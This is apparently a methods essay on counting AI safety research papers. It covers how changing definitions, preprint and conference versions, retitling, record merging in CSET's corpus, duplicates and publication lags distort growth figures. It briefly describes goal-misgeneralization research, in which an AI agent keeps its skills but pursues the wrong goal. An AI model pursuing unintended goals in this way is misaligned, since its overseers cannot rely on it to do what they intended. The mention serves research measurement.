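A bibliometric study can report growth under both the old and the new definition. Suppose a 2016 definition covers 100 papers from 2016 and 300 from 2026, while a 2026 definition covers 250 and 1,500. The annual number of papers then triples under the old definition and grows sixfold under the new one.

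| | Papers from 2016 | Papers from 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 definition | 100 | 300 | 3-fold |
| 2026 definition | 250 | 1,500 | 6-fold |

Using each year's own definition gives a 15-fold rise, from 100 to 1,500. That fairly describes the growth in work people call alignment, but the research itself grew only threefold or sixfold, depending on which definition is held fixed. The rest of the rise came from the wider meaning. Readers who think the wider meaning is an improvement can use the second row, and those who think it is a dilution can use the first.

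A language model could produce all four numbers by sorting the same abstracts twice, once with each definition. Writing the two definitions would be harder, because even in 2016 few people had stated exactly what they meant by alignment, and anyone reconstructing their definition today would already know which side it favoured.

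## Preprints, conference versions and publication dates

A paper's wording can change between versions. In 2021, researchers showed that an AI agent in an unfamiliar setting may keep its skills but use them for the wrong goal, for instance by avoiding obstacles on its way to the wrong place. They first called this an "objective robustness failure" and later "goal misgeneralization". Their work has appeared in at least four versions, with three titles and four different author lists.

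### One piece of research, four versions

The arXiv record now titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), dates from May 2021. On 23 June, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described the work in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong and the Alignment Forum that linked to the preprint. ICML's 2021 programme included *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, apparently as a workshop paper. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared in the main ICML proceedings in 2022 with five authors. The arXiv version lists a sixth author and has "generalization failure" where the conference abstract has "robustness failure". There doesn't seem to be a journal version.

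The table shows how different kinds of count would treat these versions, assuming that each count flagged the work as safety research.

| Kind of count | Items | Year |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, by date of first version | 1 | 2021 |
| arXiv, by date of latest revision | 1 | 2022 or later |
| Main conference proceedings | 1 | 2022 |
| Proceedings and workshops | 2 | 2021 and 2022 |
| arXiv and the Alignment Forum, as in Kirchner and colleagues | 2 | 2021 for both |
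| DBLP, a computer-science index that lists preprints separately | 2 | 2021 and 2022 |
| CSET's merged corpus, if the versions merge | 1 | 2021 |
| CSET's merged corpus, if they don't | 2 or 3 | 2021 and 2022 |

### How CSET's corpus merges records

The last two rows depend on a computer program. CSET's Merged Academic Corpus combines records from five sources, including arXiv, OpenAlex and the search engine Semantic Scholar, and the same article often appears in several of them. According to the documentation for ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, the program first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from every title and abstract. It then treats two records as the same article if they meet any one of three conditions:

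- They match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication).
- They match on one of those four, and also on the year or the authors' surnames.
- Their combined titles and abstracts are almost identical, and they have the same year.

For the third condition, the program uses a method called simhash to turn each text into a short code. Similar texts get similar codes, and the program allows the codes to differ in at most two places.

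The ICML paper and the current preprint on goal misgeneralization have the same title, so they need only one more match to be merged. But their abstracts differ by a few words, their years differ, and one has an extra author. ICML papers don't usually have a DOI, and the simhash test requires the same year. Only the reference lists remain, and these presumably have to be identical even though different databases extracted them. An ordinary pair of versions like this could therefore stay separate.

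A third record might connect the preprint and the conference paper if it listed the conference version's five authors and the preprint's year. It would match the conference paper on title and surnames, and the preprint on title and year. The workshop paper is harder to match because its title, abstract and author list all differ. Even the first author's surname changes, from "Langosco di Langosco" to "Langosco".

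Missing information makes merging records less reliable. Across all subjects, 51% of the Corpus's articles have no abstract and 21% have no authors. AI papers probably have more complete records, but each empty field leaves one fewer way to match them.

The rules can also merge different papers. Suppose the same two people write "A Survey of AI Incidents 2024" and, a year later, "A Survey of AI Incidents 2025". Without the numbers, the titles are identical, and so are the surnames, so the program would treat the two surveys as one article. ETO prevents a more common version of this mistake by excluding from matching any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times. Otherwise, the program might merge thousands of editorials called "Introduction" into a few.

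When ETO merges records, it keeps the earliest year but the newest title and abstract. The goal misgeneralization paper would then be dated 2021 but use vocabulary from 2022 or later. A search for "goal misgeneralization" would find it under 2021, although its authors were still using a different phrase that summer. This improves recall for the early years and so slightly offsets the drift that occurs when authors rename old work.

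If an article has several venues, ETO keeps the one that comes last alphabetically. An arXiv preprint that later appeared at "NeurIPS" would count as a NeurIPS paper, while one that later appeared at "AAAI" would still count as an arXiv paper. Anyone using the Corpus to compare preprints with conference papers would have to correct for this.

### How often titles change

Simpler methods also fail when a paper's title changes. The conference tracker's creators couldn't check 45 ICML 2026 papers for ties to safety organisations and funders because the papers had been retitled, though the tracker's safety share still includes them. If all 45 had such ties, the proportion with ties in 2026 would be 20% instead of 16%, still well below that of earlier years.

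In a count that combined arXiv with conference proceedings and matched papers by title, each of those 45 could appear twice.

In the largest study of the problem, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to trace 141,961 computer-science preprints from 2008 to 2017 to a peer-reviewed publication. They found that 65.7% were published under the same title and 11.4% under a different one, so about 15% of the published preprints had a new title.

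The 11.4% is much less certain than the 65.7%. To find retitled papers, Lin and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether two titles belonged to the same work, and required the published paper to list the preprint's first author. They report 78% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.72. But in their test, the wrong candidates shared no authors with the preprint, so the author rule alone would have rejected them all. If half the test pairs were genuine, the two scores imply that the method made no false matches but found only 56% of the genuine ones.

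If the same held for the full dataset, the true share of retitled preprints would be 11.4 / 0.56, or about 20%. But real candidates include other papers by the same first author, often on the same subject, and the test didn't measure how many of those the method would wrongly accept. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 11.4%.

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) includes arXiv papers from outside computer science. It reports that 61.1% of first-version titles were in the highest band of similarity to the published title. Many of the rest may differ only slightly. The results were similar for the last preprint versions, which suggests that authors rarely update a title on arXiv to match the published one.

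### How many preprints reach print, and how long it takes

Lin and colleagues found no published version for about 23% of the preprints. They also found that the publication rate declined over the decade, but this may be partly because newer preprints had less time to be published. When they collected their data in 2019, preprints from 2008 were more than ten years old, while those from late 2017 were less than two.

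Nearly half of the published preprints appeared in journals and about a third in conference proceedings. A count limited to conferences would have included only about a quarter of all the preprints, including unpublished ones. The conference share is probably higher in machine learning, where conferences matter more, but the study ends before most of the growth in AI safety.

Nobody seems to have measured how long safety papers take to get from arXiv to a conference. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, which shares some of safety's subjects, such as attacks on language models. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) compared 2,537 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and 2025 with preprints in arXiv's security category, and found matches for 742 (29.2%). The median preprint came out 154 days before the conference. A quarter came out no more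 than 47 days before, and a tenth at least 442 days before.

The search probably missed some preprints because it covered only one arXiv category and required at least 55% overlap between the words of the two titles. "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning" and "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" share four of the eight different words they contain, an overlap of 50%, so the search would not have matched them. Retitled papers may also have spent longer in review, which would make the true median longer than 154 days.

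Many machine-learning papers appear as preprints before a conference decides whether to accept them. Wang (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, found 1,158 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 with a preprint of the same title. Authors had posted 948 of these preprints (82%) before learning whether ICLR had accepted the paper. For ICML 2023, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of submissions were on arXiv before the submission deadline, about six months before the conference, and more than half were there before the authors received their reviews. If one conference rejects a paper and another later accepts it, publication can take a year or more.

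The lag between preprint and publication may be getting longer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction for *Everyone Else Does It*, and many said they now post their papers earlier. One explained that his main conference, ACL, used to forbid authors from posting a preprint in the two months before submission, but had recently dropped the rule. Fifteen interviews can't show how large the change is, but they are a reason not to assume the lag is constant.

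### When duplicates matter

Let R be the number of records in a year and d the share of them that are duplicates. The number of different papers is then R × (1 − d), and its growth between two years is

(R₂ / R₁) × (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁).

If d stays the same, the last two terms cancel. A database in which 30% of records are duplicates every year gives totals that are much too high but the right growth rate. If d increases, the measured growth rate is too high, as in this invented example.

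| | First year | Last year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4-fold |
| Share that are duplicates | 10% | 30% | |
| Different papers | 900 | 2,800 | 3.1-fold |

A rise in duplicates from 10% to 30% of records inflates the ratio of the final count to the initial count by a factor of 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29. In ETO's first edition, such a rise would mean that the number of distinct safety papers grew by 223% over five years, not 315%. ETO merges duplicate records, which should prevent so large an error, and there is no sign that it occurred.

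A database that did not merge preprints with conference versions would contain one duplicate for every paper that had both. Duplicates would make up 10% of records if 11% of papers had both versions, and 30% if 43% did. The security papers that Barbieri and colleagues studied would produce 742 duplicates among 3,279 records, or 23%.

Duplicate records distort safety's share of AI research less than they distort the number of safety papers, because they also inflate the total number of AI papers. They make the share too high only if they are more common among safety records than among other AI records. If 30% of safety records and 10% of other AI records were duplicates, a true share of 2% would be measured as 2.6%.

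People can also disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Barbieri and colleagues keep a conference paper and its extended journal version as two records because the journal version is a separate publication. This suits a literature review, whose readers may need both, but it is harder to justify when measuring how much safety research people do, because it counts the same experiments twice.

### What changes when a paper gets an earlier date

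Suppose that every paper appears on arXiv eight months before its conference. Eight months is an assumption, longer than the median for security papers but well within the range. The preprints from a given year then correspond to the papers that conferences will publish eight months later, when the field is larger. If the field grows by a factor of g each year and the lag is L years,

count by preprint date = count by conference date × g^L.

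ETO's safety count grew by about 33% a year. At that rate, with an eight-month lag, counting by preprint date raises the total for any year by about 21% (1.33^(8/12) ≈ 1.21). The conference tracker's count grew by an average of 96% a year between 2019 and 2026, which makes the increase about 57%. With the 154-day lag from the security conferences, the increases would be 13% and 33%, respectively.

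If the lag and the field's growth are both steady, counting by preprint date doesn't change the growth rate, but the curve reaches each level eight months sooner. If the lag grew from five months to eight, however, a count by preprint date would gain an extra 7% over that period at the lower growth rate and 18% at the higher one, without any additional research.

Conference papers come out in batches. ICLR usually takes place in spring, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December. If preprints appear eight months before the conference, switching to preprint dates would move nearly every ICLR and ICML paper into the previous year and leave nearly every NeurIPS paper in the same year. If they appear five months before, the ICML papers would stay in the same year too. A few months' difference in when authors post preprints can therefore change the shape of a year-by-year chart.

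The Merged Academic Corpus uses the earliest year in its sources, so it dates a paper by its preprint if the versions are merged, and by its publication if there is no preprint. ETO's curve should therefore run somewhat ahead of the conference tracker's for papers in both. Mixing the two kinds of date can also affect the safety share. In the extreme case where every safety paper appeared as a preprint eight months before publication and no other AI paper had a preprint, growth of 33% a year would make a true share of 2% look like 2.4%.

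### The corpus changes too

Databases take time to add new papers. ETO warns that the Corpus may be materially incomplete for the latest two years, and calls this a rough, conservative rule. If the final year of a series is 85% complete, a real fourfold increase looks like a 3.4-fold one. Safety's share of AI papers is correct only if safety papers are missing at the same rate as other AI papers. The rates may differ because arXiv papers enter databases faster than journal articles. If safety researchers rely more on arXiv than other AI researchers, safety's share will look too high in the newest data and fall as the journal articles are added.

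Barbieri and colleagues' security corpus shows how misleading a partial year can be. Its May 2026 edition contains 152 papers on the security of language models from 2025 and only 52 from 2026, but their share of each year's records rose from about 8% to 13%. Neither change is strong evidence of a change in research, because the 2026 records all come from two journals that publish surveys, and the corpus did not yet include any of that year's conference proceedings.

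Barbieri and colleagues publish each edition as a fixed file, so later additions can't change an old result unnoticed. ETO's licences don't allow this, but ETO could still publish its count for a single year, such as 2023, each time it updates the Corpus. The increases between updates would show how long it takes for a year's papers to be added.

Rules about what authors may post can cause a more lasting break in the counts. In 2025, for example, arXiv limited computer-science review articles and position papers. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and presented the change mainly as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, although 404 Media first suggested that arXiv had stopped accepting all computer-science papers still under review, and later corrected its story.

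Because of the change, some safety reviews and position papers will never appear on arXiv, and others will appear months later than they would have before, after a journal or conference accepts them. If a tenth of safety preprints were of these kinds and half of them disappeared, the annual arXiv count of safety papers would fall by 5%. Safety's share of AI preprints would fall only if reviews and position papers were more common in safety than in the rest of AI. That seems plausible for a young field whose researchers still argue about its scope, but nobody appears to have measured it. Excluding reviews and position papers from every year, including those before the change, would remove the break in the counts.

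### A rule for comparable counts

Two projects can compare their yearly counts if both count each piece of research once, under the year of its first full-length public version, and leave out years that ended less than two years before they collected their data. Under this rule, the goal misgeneralization work would count once, in 2021. Each project should also say which kinds of paper it includes, how many records it had before merging versions of the same work, and when it collected them. A result might read, "1,200 works first public in 2023, merged from 1,500 records collected in March 2026, excluding reviews and position papers."

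A dataset that covers only conference proceedings doesn't include the date each paper first became public. To make a preprint-based count comparable, researchers should limit it to works that appeared at the same conferences and date them by conference year. If 700 of the 1,200 works in the preprint-based count appeared at those conferences, only those 700, grouped by conference year, should be compared with the proceedings total.
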